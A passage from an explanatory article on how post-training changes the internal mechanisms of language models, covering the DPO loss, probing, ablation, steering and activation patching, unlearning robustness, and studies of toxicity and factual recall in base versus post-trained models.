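# How post-training changes the internal mechanisms behind refusal, truthfulness and confidence in language models

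## Post-training and the tools for looking inside a model

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Developers build it in two steps, pretraining and post-training. In pretraining, they run it over trillions of words and adjust its weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it computes, so that it gets better at predicting the next piece of text. The result is a base model, which will continue almost any text. Given a question, it may write an answer or five more questions, as in an exam paper. In post-training, the developers train the same network further, on far less data, so that it follows instructions, refuses harmful requests and answers in a useful form. The chat assistants people use every day are post-trained models.

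Post-training obviously changes how a model behaves, but it is less clear what changes inside the model. A base model already holds a great many facts and some internal signal that separates true statements from false ones. Post-training might rewrite this machinery, or it might leave it alone and add a small control on top. Researchers try to find out by comparing what happens inside a base model and its post-trained descendant. This requires both sets of weights, which developers do not always publish. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) point out in *Olmo 3* that the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model has no public base version. Most of the experiments use open models of 1 to 14 billion parameters, which are much smaller than the leading commercial systems.

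### From base model to assistant

The general recipe for post-training goes back to InstructGPT, which OpenAI described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). InstructGPT had the same architecture as GPT-3 and differed only in its further training on human data. The version that matters most here is from *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), which released all its data and a saved model after every stage. It took Llama-3.1-8B, a base model from Meta, through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), preference optimisation, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The recipe is still in use, and *OLMo-Detect* (2026) follows it with different data.

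One invented question can show what the training data look like at each stage. A baker fills 6 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 50. How many rolls are left?

In SFT, the training example is the question and a worked solution that ends in 22. Training raises the probability the model assigns to each successive word of that solution. The objective is the same as in pretraining, but the text is of a chosen kind. The model learns to refuse in the same way, from examples that pair a harmful request with a response declining it. About 12% of the Tülu 3 prompts at this stage concern safety and other cases where the model should not simply comply.

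In preference optimisation, each example pairs a question with two responses, one marked as better. Lambert and colleagues sampled four responses per prompt from different models and had GPT-4o grade each from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. They used the response with the highest average as the preferred one and picked the rejected one at random from the lower-rated responses. For the baker question, the preferred response might reach 22 and the rejected one stop at 72.

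In RLVR the example contains only the question and the number 22. The model writes a solution, a program extracts the final number, and the reward is 10 if that number matches and 0 otherwise. Training then makes rewarded solutions more probable, with a penalty for drifting away from the model as it was at the start of the stage.

| Stage (8-billion model) | Training data | Learning rate | School arithmetic (GSM8K) | Average of six safety tests |
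|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 939,344 prompts with responses | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 76.2 | 93.1 |
| Preference optimisation | 271,409 pairs | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 84.3 | 87.2 |
| RLVR | about 30,000 prompts with a checker | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 87.6 | 85.5 |

The last two columns show that arithmetic improved at every stage, while the safety score was highest right after SFT. A finding about "the post-trained model" can therefore depend on which saved model the experimenters used.

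A base model may already have been trained on instructions. Ettinger and colleagues trained their Olmo 3 base models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then on another 100 billion that deliberately included instructions and reasoning traces to prepare the models for post-training. Comparing such a base model with its post-trained version misses any changes those examples had already made. For the 32-billion-parameter model, training the base took about 47 days on a cluster of up to 1,024 processors, and post-training took about 9, including repeated runs to find good settings. The team also released models trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base, without SFT or preference optimisation, which lets others study that stage alone.

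### The DPO loss

Preference optimisation used to require a separate reward model, which developers trained to predict which response people would prefer. They then used reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce responses with high predicted reward. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, a method that removes the need for the reward model. The Tülu 3 recipe uses a variant of DPO that corrects for response length.

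The older method looks for a model $\pi$ with the highest average reward $r(x,y)$ for response $y$ to prompt $x$, minus $\beta$ times a measure of how far $\pi$ has moved from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. This problem has an exact solution: the best $\pi(y|x)$ is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$. Solving for the reward gives $\beta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$ plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. Now assume, as the older method does, that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the difference between their rewards. The prompt term cancels, and a loss on the language model itself is left:

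$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)\right]$$

Here $y_w$ is the preferred response and $y_l$ is the rejected one. $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is normally a frozen copy of the SFT model. $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all pairs. The objective measures how much more probable each response has become since the start of training, and training makes that increase larger for the preferred response than for the rejected one.

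At the first step the two models are identical, so both logarithms are 0, $\sigma(0)$ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.693. Suppose the preferred response then becomes twice as probable and the rejected one half as probable. With $\beta = 0.1$, the bracket rises to 0.139 and the loss falls to 0.626. Pairs that the model still ranks incorrectly get the most weight in the update. The loss would also fall if both responses became less probable, as long as the rejected one's probability fell by a larger factor. Reducing the loss requires only a change in the relative probability of the two texts, which the network might make with old components or new ones, without learning a new fact or concept.

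### What happens to a token inside the network

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and uses vectors with 4,096 entries. Each layer has two parts. Attention heads move information between token positions, so the vector at the end of "The city of Chicago is in Canada." can include information about Chicago from earlier positions. The MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small neural network, then processes each position separately.

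Each part reads the vector, computes something from it and adds the result back. This running sum is called the residual stream, and its value at one layer and one token position is an activation. Because every component adds to the same vector, layer 20 can use information that layer 5 added. Much of the research is a search for directions in the space of activations, meaning vectors along which a property such as truth varies.

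After the last layer, the model rescales the vector and multiplies it by a matrix, the unembedding, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, $p_i = e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$, where $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$. With only two tokens, logits of 3 and 1 give probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, and so do logits of 103 and 101, because the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Two models can therefore rank all tokens in the same order but differ in confidence, because the differences between their logits can be larger or smaller.

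### A direction in two dimensions

This example uses a residual stream with 2 dimensions instead of 4,096. The four statements below come from *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023). The activations are invented and represent the residual stream at the end of each statement.

| Statement | Label | Activation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The city of Tokyo is in Japan. | true | (2.5, 1) | 2.3 |
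| The Spanish word 'carne' means 'meat'. | true | (0.5, 3) | 2.7 |
| The city of Hanoi is in Poland. | false | (−0.5, −3) | −2.7 |
| The Spanish word 'fruta' means 'goat'. | false | (−2.5, −1) | −2.3 |

The mean of the true statements is (1.5, 2) and the mean of the false ones is (−1.5, −2). Subtracting the second from the first gives (3, 4), the difference in means. Its length is 5, so the same direction at length 1 is (0.6, 0.8).

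This direction can be used as a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from activations. If a new statement, "The city of Chicago is in Canada", has the activation (1, −2), its score is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × (−2) = −1.0. The logistic function turns this score into a probability of 0.27 that the statement is true, so the probe classifies it as false.

Ablation subtracts the part of the activation that lies along the direction and leaves the rest unchanged: (1, −2) − (−1.0) × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.6, −1.2). The new score is 0.6 × 1.6 − 0.8 × 1.2 = 0, which gives a probability of 0.5, so the probe no longer separates the two classes. Steering adds the direction instead. Adding the full difference (3, 4) to the original activation gives (4, 2), with a score of 4.0 and a probability of 0.98.

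The numbers are this neat because the two means lie on opposite sides of zero. Marks and Tegmark arrange this for their probes by subtracting the overall mean from their data. Ablation in a running model usually acts on raw activations, where both means may lie on the same side of zero. If true statements averaged 9 along the direction and false ones 4, ablation would move every statement to 0, below the false average, so it would partly push statements towards "false".

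### What each tool can establish

A probe with high accuracy shows that an activation contains information that a weighted sum can read, but not that the rest of the network uses it. Marks and Tegmark tested the two things separately, using probes trained by difference in means and by logistic regression. Logistic regression, the more common method, looks for the boundary that best separates the classes, and its direction may tilt away from the truth direction to avoid interference from an overlapping feature. On statements about Spanish words, the two kinds of probe were about equally accurate. They then added each probe's direction to the activations of false statements and measured how far the model's answer moved, on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model labels false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it labels true ones. With probes trained on statements about cities,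 the logistic-regression direction scored 0.13 and the difference-in-means direction 0.77 in the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the scores were nearly equal, at 0.55 and 0.58.

A direction can control a model's output without representing what its name suggests. In the same experiments, Marks and Tegmark built another direction from text that had nothing to do with truth and differed only in whether the last word was likely or unlikely. It classified truth worse than chance on some datasets, but still scored 0.70 as a steering vector in the 13-billion-parameter model. Truth and probability are strongly correlated (0.95) on the Spanish test statements, which may be why steering along either direction changes the answer. A fair test of steering also needs a random vector of the same length as a control, since a large enough push in almost any direction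 disturbs a model.

Ablation instead removes a direction to test whether the behaviour depends on it. If the behaviour disappears, the direction, or something mixed up with it, was necessary. If the behaviour survives, the network may hold the same information along a second direction. Later layers may also write the direction back after its removal. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) add a refusal direction at only one layer but ablate it at every layer and token position.

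Patching can be done without first finding a direction in the model's activations. Marks and Tegmark gave the model two labelled examples followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They first ran the prompt with Toronto in place of Chicago, which makes the statement true, and stored every activation. Then they reran the Chicago version, each time swapping in one stored activation at a single layer and position, and recorded how far the odds moved from "FALSE" to "TRUE". In the 13-billion-parameter model, three places mattered: the city's name, the end of the statement with its full stop, and a last group of activations that directly encodes the answer. A successful patch shows that the activation at that place is enough to change the answer in that prompt, but it doesn't show what the activation encodes. Marks and Tegmark hypothesized that the activations at the end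 of the statement encode whether it is true, and they used probes to test this.

The method also requires a model that can do the task. Du and colleagues found that an SFT version of Mistral-7B gave "TRUE" an average probability of 78% when negated Spanish statements were false. Almost any patch then appeared to work, so the resulting map was meaningless.

The logit lens applies the unembedding to an activation from the middle of the network, as though the network ended there, and lists the tokens with the highest scores. When Marks and Tegmark did this with the last of their three groups of activations, the top tokens were words like "true" and "TRUE", so they could tell that those activations already encoded the answer. The lens only detects information that is already aligned with output tokens. An earlier layer may encode the truth value along a direction that later layers have not yet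 converted into that form, in which case the lens output will look like noise. Sparse autoencoders, which learn thousands of directions at once without labels, can be used to look for that kind of content.

### Comparing two models

A vector from one network may not mean anything in another. Two networks that start from different random weights could do the same computation with their coordinates rotated, and then the angle between a direction from one and a direction from the other would be arbitrary. A post-trained model avoids this problem because it starts from the base model's weights. In Tülu 3, SFT starts from Llama-3.1-8B, preference optimisation from the SFT model, and RLVR from the preference-optimised model, with small steps throughout. A component that responded to a certain pattern of coordinates before training should mostly still respond to it afterwards, though long enough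 training could change this. Du and colleagues compare Llama-3.1-8B with Meta's Instruct version and with the Tülu 3 SFT model. The two post-trained models come from the same base but were trained on different data, and neither is an earlier stage of the other.

The usual measure of agreement between two directions is cosine similarity, $\cos(a,b) = \frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. What counts as a high value depends on the number of dimensions. If both vectors are scaled to length 1 and one is taken as an axis, the cosine is the other vector's coordinate along that axis. The squares of all its coordinates add up to 1, so with 4,096 of them the average square is 1/4,096 and the typical size of a coordinate is 1/64, or about 0.016. In two dimensions the typical size is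 about 0.71, so two-dimensional drawings are a poor guide to what counts as high in a model.

A cosine of 0.1 between directions from a base model and a model trained from it is more than six times the typical chance value of 0.016. The resemblance is still weak, because the squared cosine is the share of one vector's squared length that lies along the other, and here that share is 1%. The chance value also assumes that vectors are spread evenly over all dimensions. If most of the variation in a model's activations fell within 100 dimensions, unrelated directions would typically have cosines of around 0.1. Directions computed from the same activations with shuffled labels give a more realistic baseline.

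A more practical comparison is transfer, which means finding a direction in one model and using it in the other. Forward transfer goes from the base model to the post-trained one, and backward transfer goes the other way. Patching can also be done across models, by placing an activation from one into a run of the other. Transfer and cosine can give different results. Suppose the base model's truth direction in the two-dimensional example had been (1, 0). Its cosine with (0.6, 0.8) is only 0.6, yet it classifies all four statements in the table correctly. However, it scores the Chicago statement at +1 and so wrongly classifies it as true. How well a direction transfers therefore depends on the test statements as well as the two models.

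For the same reason, a transfer score needs a comparison. Du and colleagues compare the borrowed direction with the receiving model's own, which shows how much effectiveness is lost by borrowing. It is just as important to know how well the direction works in the model it came from. If a direction from the base model barely affects the base model itself, its failure in the post-trained model is little evidence of what post-training changed.

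## What it means to edit a model or to overlay it

Suppose a base model readily completes insults and its post-trained version doesn't. Some components of the base model respond to a hostile context by raising the scores for rude words. Post-training could have dealt with these components in four ways.

In an *overlay*, the old components still respond to the same inputs and add the same vectors to the residual stream, but training has added a small control that determines whether their result reaches the output. In *rerouting*, the old components keep their weights but no longer activate, because training has changed the activations that reach them. In *repurposing*, an internal feature remains but has a new trigger or a new effect, as when the signal for a hostile context now starts a polite refusal. In *overwriting*, the old representation can no longer be recovered. A workable test is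 whether the model needs as much training to regain the representation as a similar model that never had it would need to learn it.

Overlay and rerouting leave the model's old mechanisms usable, while repurposing and overwriting edit them. Each term applies to one ability at a time, because the same training run could overlay the model's ability to write insults and overwrite its knowledge of an obscure fact.

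### Three levels of change

The claim that post-training changes a model "only a little" can refer to its outputs (the probabilities it gives to next tokens), its activations on the same text, or its weights. A change can be large by one of these measures and small by another. Swapping two neurons in an MLP, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, changes the weights at those positions but leaves the residual stream exactly the same. Tiny changes to millions of weights can add up over many layers and produce very different text. Even for weights alone, "only a little" may mean that each weight moves slightly, that only a few weights move, or that the whole change has a short description.

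The definitions lead to different predictions for the measurements that researchers can make:

| Change | Forward transfer | Backward transfer | Speed of reversal | Spread of weight changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlay | Old directions still classify and steer | Old directions work; the new control's direction does little in the base model | Fast, by removing the control | Concentrated in the control |
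| Rerouting | Old directions still steer, but a probe may misclassify shifted activations | The learned shift also suppresses the behaviour in the base model | Fast, by shifting activations back | Possibly thin and wide |
| Repurposing | A probe still finds the feature, but its trigger or effect differs | The same mismatch in reverse | Intermediate, since only connections need relearning | Around the feature's inputs or outputs |
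| Overwriting | Fails | Fails for the replacement | Slow, like learning afresh | Heavy where the old representation was |

These are tendencies, and the last column is the least reliable because the training method also affects how widely changes spread. Fast reversal is evidence against overwriting, but it doesn't distinguish overlay from rerouting. To tell those two apart, researchers need to check whether the old components still activate on the old inputs.

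### Two models with the same outputs

Two models could both behave as if they had never seen Korean and give identical probabilities to every token on every prompt, so no conversation could distinguish them. Yet one could be a bilingual model with an added control that suppresses Korean, and the other a model in which training has destroyed the Korean representations.

Measurements inside the models could distinguish the overlaid model from the overwritten one. A direction that separates Korean sentences by topic in the original bilingual model should still work in the overlaid model but fail in the overwritten one. Ablating the control that suppresses Korean should restore the language only in the overlaid model. Ablation can miss a second control, but retraining doesn't require knowing where the controls are. If retraining on a little Korean text restores fluency much faster than the same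 text teaches a model that never knew Korean, something useful had survived.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a second model, the oracle, on the English alone. Then they trained two students to match the oracle's output probabilities on both languages. One student started from the bilingual model and the other from random weights. Both matched the oracle almost perfectly. The team then trained both students and the oracle on Korean for 500 steps. The student that started from the bilingual model relearned Korean quickly, while the other took about as long as the oracle to learn it. The pattern held at every learning rate they tried, and in a version where the models had to lose multiplication and division but keep addition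 and subtraction.

The student with random weights had never learned Korean, so it represents a model whose Korean has been completely overwritten. The experiment doesn't show what survived in the other student. It may have kept the ability to use Korean, or only general-purpose parts, such as good vectors for Korean characters, that make the language easier to relearn.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test that deals with this problem for facts. They took models that had been trained to unlearn a set of facts, fine-tuned them on some of those facts, and tested them on others that couldn't be guessed from the first group. For information learned in pretraining, the fine-tuning recovered 88% of the accuracy the models had before unlearning. The fine-tuning data didn't contain the answers, so the weights must still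 have held them.

Overwriting also comes in degrees. Lee, Foote and colleagues mixed random noise into the weights of a model after unlearning, then trained it to reproduce the outputs it gave before the noise was added. With more noise, the unlearned ability was harder to relearn, but this training took more compute.

### The wrapper experiments

*Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to see what fine-tuning does to an existing ability. The team trained small transformers on strings from an artificial grammar, so they knew exactly which abilities each model had. One task was to count how often a given letter occurs in a string. In the most extreme setting, 99.9% of the pretraining examples for this task involved counting the letter a, and 0.1% involved counting b. The team then fine-tuned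 the model to count b on strings that nearly always or always contained one more b than a. A model could get these right by counting a, as before, and adding 1.

That is roughly what happened. The fine-tuned model counted b's well only when the strings had this regularity, and its accuracy at counting a's collapsed. Yet a linear probe could usually still recover the number of a's from its activations. When the researchers removed 5 to 15 neurons, chosen for their effect on the old task, the model could count a's again and got worse at the new task. They called the added part a "wrapper". In the terms above, it is an overlay, but also partly a case of repurposing, because it uses the old count for something new.

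The evidence from retraining was weaker in this setting. The fine-tuned model took about 3,000 steps to relearn to count *a* perfectly, compared with 4,500 for a control model pretrained to count *b*. When pretraining had included more examples of *b*, recovery took only 100 to 1,000 steps.

The wrapper was clearest when the learning rate in fine-tuning was a hundredth of the pretraining rate. At a tenth of the pretraining rate, the probe lost some accuracy for models that had seen little of b in pretraining. In a related experiment with transformers compiled from hand-written programs, the larger rate changed which letters the model attended to, but only when the model couldn't use its old ability as a shortcut on the fine-tuning data.

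Jain and colleagues then moved to a model that writes short children's stories and fine-tuned it in several ways to avoid plot twists. One version ended up with twists in 12% of its stories, the same share as a control model that had never seen a twist in pretraining. They trained both to write twists again, and a classifier counted the results:

| Model | Before retraining | After 30 steps | After 300 steps | After 3,000 steps |
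|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twists suppressed by fine-tuning | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| No twists in pretraining | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

The two models behaved alike at the start, but the one that had once been able to write twists regained that ability faster than the control learned it. The control caught up by the end, so comparing only the final scores would have missed the difference.

### How DPO makes a model less toxic

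The next question was whether real preference training also leaves a wrapper. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train GPT-2 Medium, a 24-layer base model, on pairs of toxic and harmless continuations of Wikipedia sentences. The model's average toxicity score on 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

To find the components responsible for toxicity, they split each MLP into its neurons. Each neuron has a key vector $k_i$, which determines when it switches on, and a value vector $v_i$, which it adds to the residual stream:

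$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i \sigma(k_i \cdot x)\, v_i$$

Here $\sigma$ is the GELU activation function, which leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings negative ones close to 0. A probe for toxic text identified the 128 neurons whose value vectors pointed closest to the toxic direction. Many of these raised the scores of swear words and insults.

DPO hardly changed the toxic neurons. Every set of weights in the network, including these neurons' keys and values, had a cosine above 0.99 with its original. But the neurons' activation fell. An invented example with two dimensions shows how this can happen through rerouting, in which earlier layers change the input to a neuron that itself stays the same. If a toxic neuron has the key (1, −1) and the activation reaching it is (2, 1), their dot product is 1 and the neuron's value vector enters the residual stream at strength 0.84. If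 earlier layers then shift the activation by (−1, 0.5), it becomes (1, 1.5), and the dot product drops to −0.5 and the strength to −0.15.

The shift came from slight changes to many value vectors in earlier layers. Most of the corresponding neurons had small negative activations on the toxic prompts, so changing a value vector pushed the residual stream in the direction opposite to the change. The researchers could also undo the training by adjusting a few existing weights, which brought toxicity back to 0.458.

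They noted that the changes they found were spread thinly, while Jain and colleagues had found concentrated ones. They suggested that this was because DPO penalises movement away from the reference model, which ordinary fine-tuning usually doesn't. This is plausible, but the two studies also differ in their models, data and tasks, and neither tested the penalty on its own.

The toxic neurons explain much less of DPO's effect than this account implied. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) repeated the training on GPT-2 Medium and three newer models. In each base model, they then set the 256 most toxic neurons to their average post-DPO activations and changed nothing else. If DPO worked mainly by silencing those neurons, this patch should have removed most of the toxicity.

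| Model | Original toxicity | After DPO | 256 toxic neurons patched | Four neuron groups patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 |

It reproduced about 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 Medium and 3% in Llama. The rest came from small shifts in neurons across the network. Just over half of all neurons moved the output away from toxicity, while the others moved it towards toxicity, but by less in total.

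The four groups in the last column contain every neuron that moved away from toxicity. They differ in whether the neuron's value vector points towards or away from the toxic direction, and in whether its activation was positive or negative before DPO. Patching all four groups matched or nearly matched DPO, but this test favours the patch because it leaves out the neurons that moved towards toxicity. Yang and colleagues also ran a test that didn't rely on knowing what DPO had changed. They took the 55% of neurons most aligned with or against the probe and changed their activations by 1% in the direction that should reduce toxicity. This did at least as well as DPO in all four models, though the output matched ordinary text somewhat less closely. Small shifts across many neurons are therefore enough to produce the effect. The division into four groups is less certain, because when the team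 used several directions for toxicity in GPT-2 Medium, a neuron could count as toxic along one and anti-toxic along another.

So the original study was right that the toxic components remain after training, but rerouting around them is only part of how DPO works. The rest doesn't fit neatly into any of the four categories, because the old components remain, as in an overlay, but there is no small control to remove.

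Training such as DPO might act like a shift along one direction because each row of the unembedding scores one token, so moving the final activation along the difference between two rows favours one token over the other. *MetaSteer* (2026) describes DPO this way, as an approximately fixed vector added to the activations, but notes that the argument is exact only for a single next-token comparison and does not guarantee a common direction when the pair of competing tokens varies between examples.

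### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou and colleagues made a broader claim about post-training, the superficial alignment hypothesis, in *LIMA* (2023). It holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that post-training teaches it which format to use with people. To test this, they fine-tuned a model on only 1,000 examples. Human judges tended to prefer its answers to those of Alpaca 65B, which was fine-tuned on 52 times as much data. The LIMA model was less reliable on safety, responding safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, including only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent.

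Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tested the hypothesis by checking whether performance stops improving after a few examples. They fine-tuned Llama and Mistral models of several sizes and scored them on standard benchmarks instead of by human preference. Performance kept rising with the number of examples, following a power law. Suitable post-training also made the models better at using new knowledge in multi-step questions. They concluded that the hypothesis is "at best, an over-simplification".

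That conclusion depends on what the hypothesis promises, and its original wording doesn't say how good the model has to become. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, gave it a form that includes a target score. For a task $T$, a target score $\delta$ and a model with weights $\theta$, they define

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

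This is the length of the shortest program $P$ that reaches the target when it can use the model. Any prompt, compressed training examples or new weights in the program count towards its length. The hypothesis then becomes that, with a pretrained model available, a short program is enough for many tasks that would otherwise need a long one.

The results support this version. With a program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model solved 72.2% of school arithmetic problems. Without help, the base models tested scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best measured score. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits improved the score little. Part of that drop in program length may come from the post-training data, which included the training examples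 for this benchmark. These program lengths are upper bounds, because nobody can prove that a shorter program doesn't exist.

However, a short program doesn't imply an overlay. "Set every weight in layer 5 to zero" is a very short instruction, but it would destroy a great deal. Program length measures how much information an adaptation needs, not what it does to existing components.

A more informative test restricts where the change can be made. In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025), Chen and colleagues adapted only the final output layer of a base model, leaving every earlier computation unchanged. This reproduced the post-trained model's safety and low toxicity, but not its results on arithmetic or on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. Vergara-Browne and colleagues object that a model may already have knowledge that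 a single linear layer can't read out, so the failure on arithmetic doesn't show that post-training taught the model arithmetic. The success on safety is easier to interpret. Changing the output layer alone can produce the behaviour, although ordinary post-training is free to change every layer and may not work that way.

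## Stored factual knowledge

A base model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" must hold that fact in its weights in some form. *How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) summarises how earlier work explains the recall of such facts. An early attention layer gathers the parts of a name at the name's last token. The MLPs use the result like a database key to look up what the weights associate with that name, and add it to the residual stream. A later attention layer then picks out the part needed for the answer and carries it to the position where the model predicts the answer. Post-training could change any of these steps.

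### Tracing a fact before and after post-training

Du and colleagues compared base and post-trained models on factual knowledge, truthfulness, refusal and confidence. They mainly studied the Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B families. In each family, they used the base model, a version with only SFT, and the developer's instruct version, which went through every stage of post-training. The Llama SFT version is the Tülu 3 model described earlier, and the Mistral one was trained on the older Tülu 2 data.

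To study factual knowledge, they used causal tracing, the kind of patching that Marks and Tegmark had applied to statements about Chicago and Toronto. For example, they paired the true statement "The city of Paris is in France" with the false statement "The city of Seattle is in France". They patched activations from the Paris run into the Seattle run, one layer and token at a time, and scored each patch by the logarithm of P("TRUE")/P("FALSE").

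The Seattle prompt might normally give "TRUE" a probability of 0.02 and "FALSE" 0.98, for a score of −3.9. If patching the activation at one layer and token changes these to 0.9 and 0.1, the score rises to 2.2, so that activation carries information that decides the answer. Du and colleagues put four labelled examples before each statement and averaged the scores over 25 to 487 pairs per dataset for Llama, which produced a map for each model with one number per layer and token. The high values were at the subject (the city), the object (the country) and the last token.

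They then measured the correlation between each base model's map and the maps of its post-trained versions:

| Compared with the base model | Correlation on six template datasets | Largest difference at one point (scale 0 to 1) | Correlation on facts from the SFT data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama instruct | 0.981 to 0.997 | 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.998 |
| Llama SFT | 0.979 to 0.998 | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.997 |
| Mistral instruct | 0.984 to 0.997 | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.999 |
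| Mistral SFT | 0.968 to 0.988 | 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.997 |

The Mistral SFT row leaves out negated Spanish statements, which that model couldn't judge.

The last column reports a test of whether post-training affects only the facts that occur in its own data. GPT-4o extracted 100 facts from the Tülu data and wrote a false version of each. Because these statements vary in form, Du and colleagues grouped the tokens into those that differ between the two versions, the last token, and the rest. The maps again agreed closely. But the examples include the location of the Eiffel Tower and the author of *The Great Gatsby*, which the base models had almost certainly learned already. The test therefore provides little evidence about facts that models first learn in post-training.

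### How much the correlations prove

Some of the agreement follows from the experiment's design. The two prompts in a pair are identical up to the city's name, and in this kind of language model, activations at each token depend only on that token and the ones before it. The activations before the name are therefore identical too, and patching them has no effect in any model. Patching the earliest layers at the name itself is nearly equivalent to replacing the name in the prompt, so it should affect the output of every model that can do the task.

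The scoring method also increases the measured agreement between the models. Du and colleagues divided each map's range into 20 equal bins, set the lower ten to 0 and assigned the upper ten values from 0.1 to 1. If the raw scores run from −6 to 4, everything below −1 becomes 0. A patch that raises the raw score to −5.5 in one model and −1.5 in the other therefore gets 0 in both, although the gap is 40% of the range. Each map is also scaled to its own range, so a patch can get the same score in both models even if its effect is half as large in one.

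A correlation over a map that is mostly zeros can also stay high when the important values change a lot. Suppose a map has 100 points, of which 90 are 0 in both models and ten are 1 in the base model. If five of those ten drop to 0.5 after post-training and the other five stay at 1, the correlation is still 0.94. The largest differences in the table are therefore more informative than the correlation. On statements that one number is smaller than another, Llama instruct differs from its base by 0.5 at a subject or object token. That is about a quarter of the raw range, or more if the lower value was one of those set to 0.

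The task also only requires the model to judge short statements as true or false, so it could miss cases where the model still recognizes a fact but can no longer produce it unprompted. Two of the six template datasets compare numbers, which is closer to calculating than to recalling a stored fact. Because the maps are averages, damage to a few facts among hundreds would barely change them.

A map of activations doesn't show which weights hold a fact. Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, point out that patching an activation also replaces everything that earlier layers put into it, so patching can't distinguish a layer that retrieves a fact from one that passes it along. *Balancing Knowledge Updates* (2025) gets somewhat closer to finding those weights by tracing MLPs and attention separately. In Qwen2.5-7B, it finds strong effects from MLPs in the middle layers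 and from attention in roughly the first five layers. The maps from Du and colleagues combine the effects of MLPs and attention.

So the results make a wholesale relocation of simple, well-known facts unlikely. They are too coarse to show that post-training leaves storage unchanged.

### Patching between the two models

Du and colleagues also took the stored activation from one model and placed it in a run of the other. Base activations almost always worked in the post-trained model, and were nearly as effective as its own, according to the team's slides. Post-trained activations often failed in the base model. The researchers conclude that post-training keeps the old representations of facts and develops new ones.

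The first half of this reading, that post-training does not overwrite stored factual knowledge, is well supported. If an activation copied from the base model flips the post-trained model's answer, the post-trained model's later layers can still use the base model's representation, which they could not do if post-training had overwritten it.

The second half is less certain, because a simple shift could produce the same asymmetry. Suppose one coordinate in the base model is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and later layers produce the answer "TRUE" whenever it is above 0. Post-training then lowers the coordinate by 3 for every statement, perhaps as a side effect of a new answering style, and the threshold in later layers falls to −3. True statements are now at −2 and false ones at −4. Forward patching works for a true statement because its base activation, 1, is above the new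 threshold. Backward patching fails because its post-trained activation, −2, is below the base model's threshold. In this example, post-training has only shifted an existing representation and has not created a new one for any fact.

Patching false statements into true ones would separate the two explanations. If the difference between the models is only a shift, the asymmetry should reverse, because a base-model activation of −1 for a false statement would still count as true in the post-trained model. Another test would be to subtract the average difference between the two models' activations before patching. Du and colleagues present the cross-model results as heat maps without summary scores, so it is hard to tell how often backward patching failed or by how much.

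### What happens when fine-tuning teaches new facts

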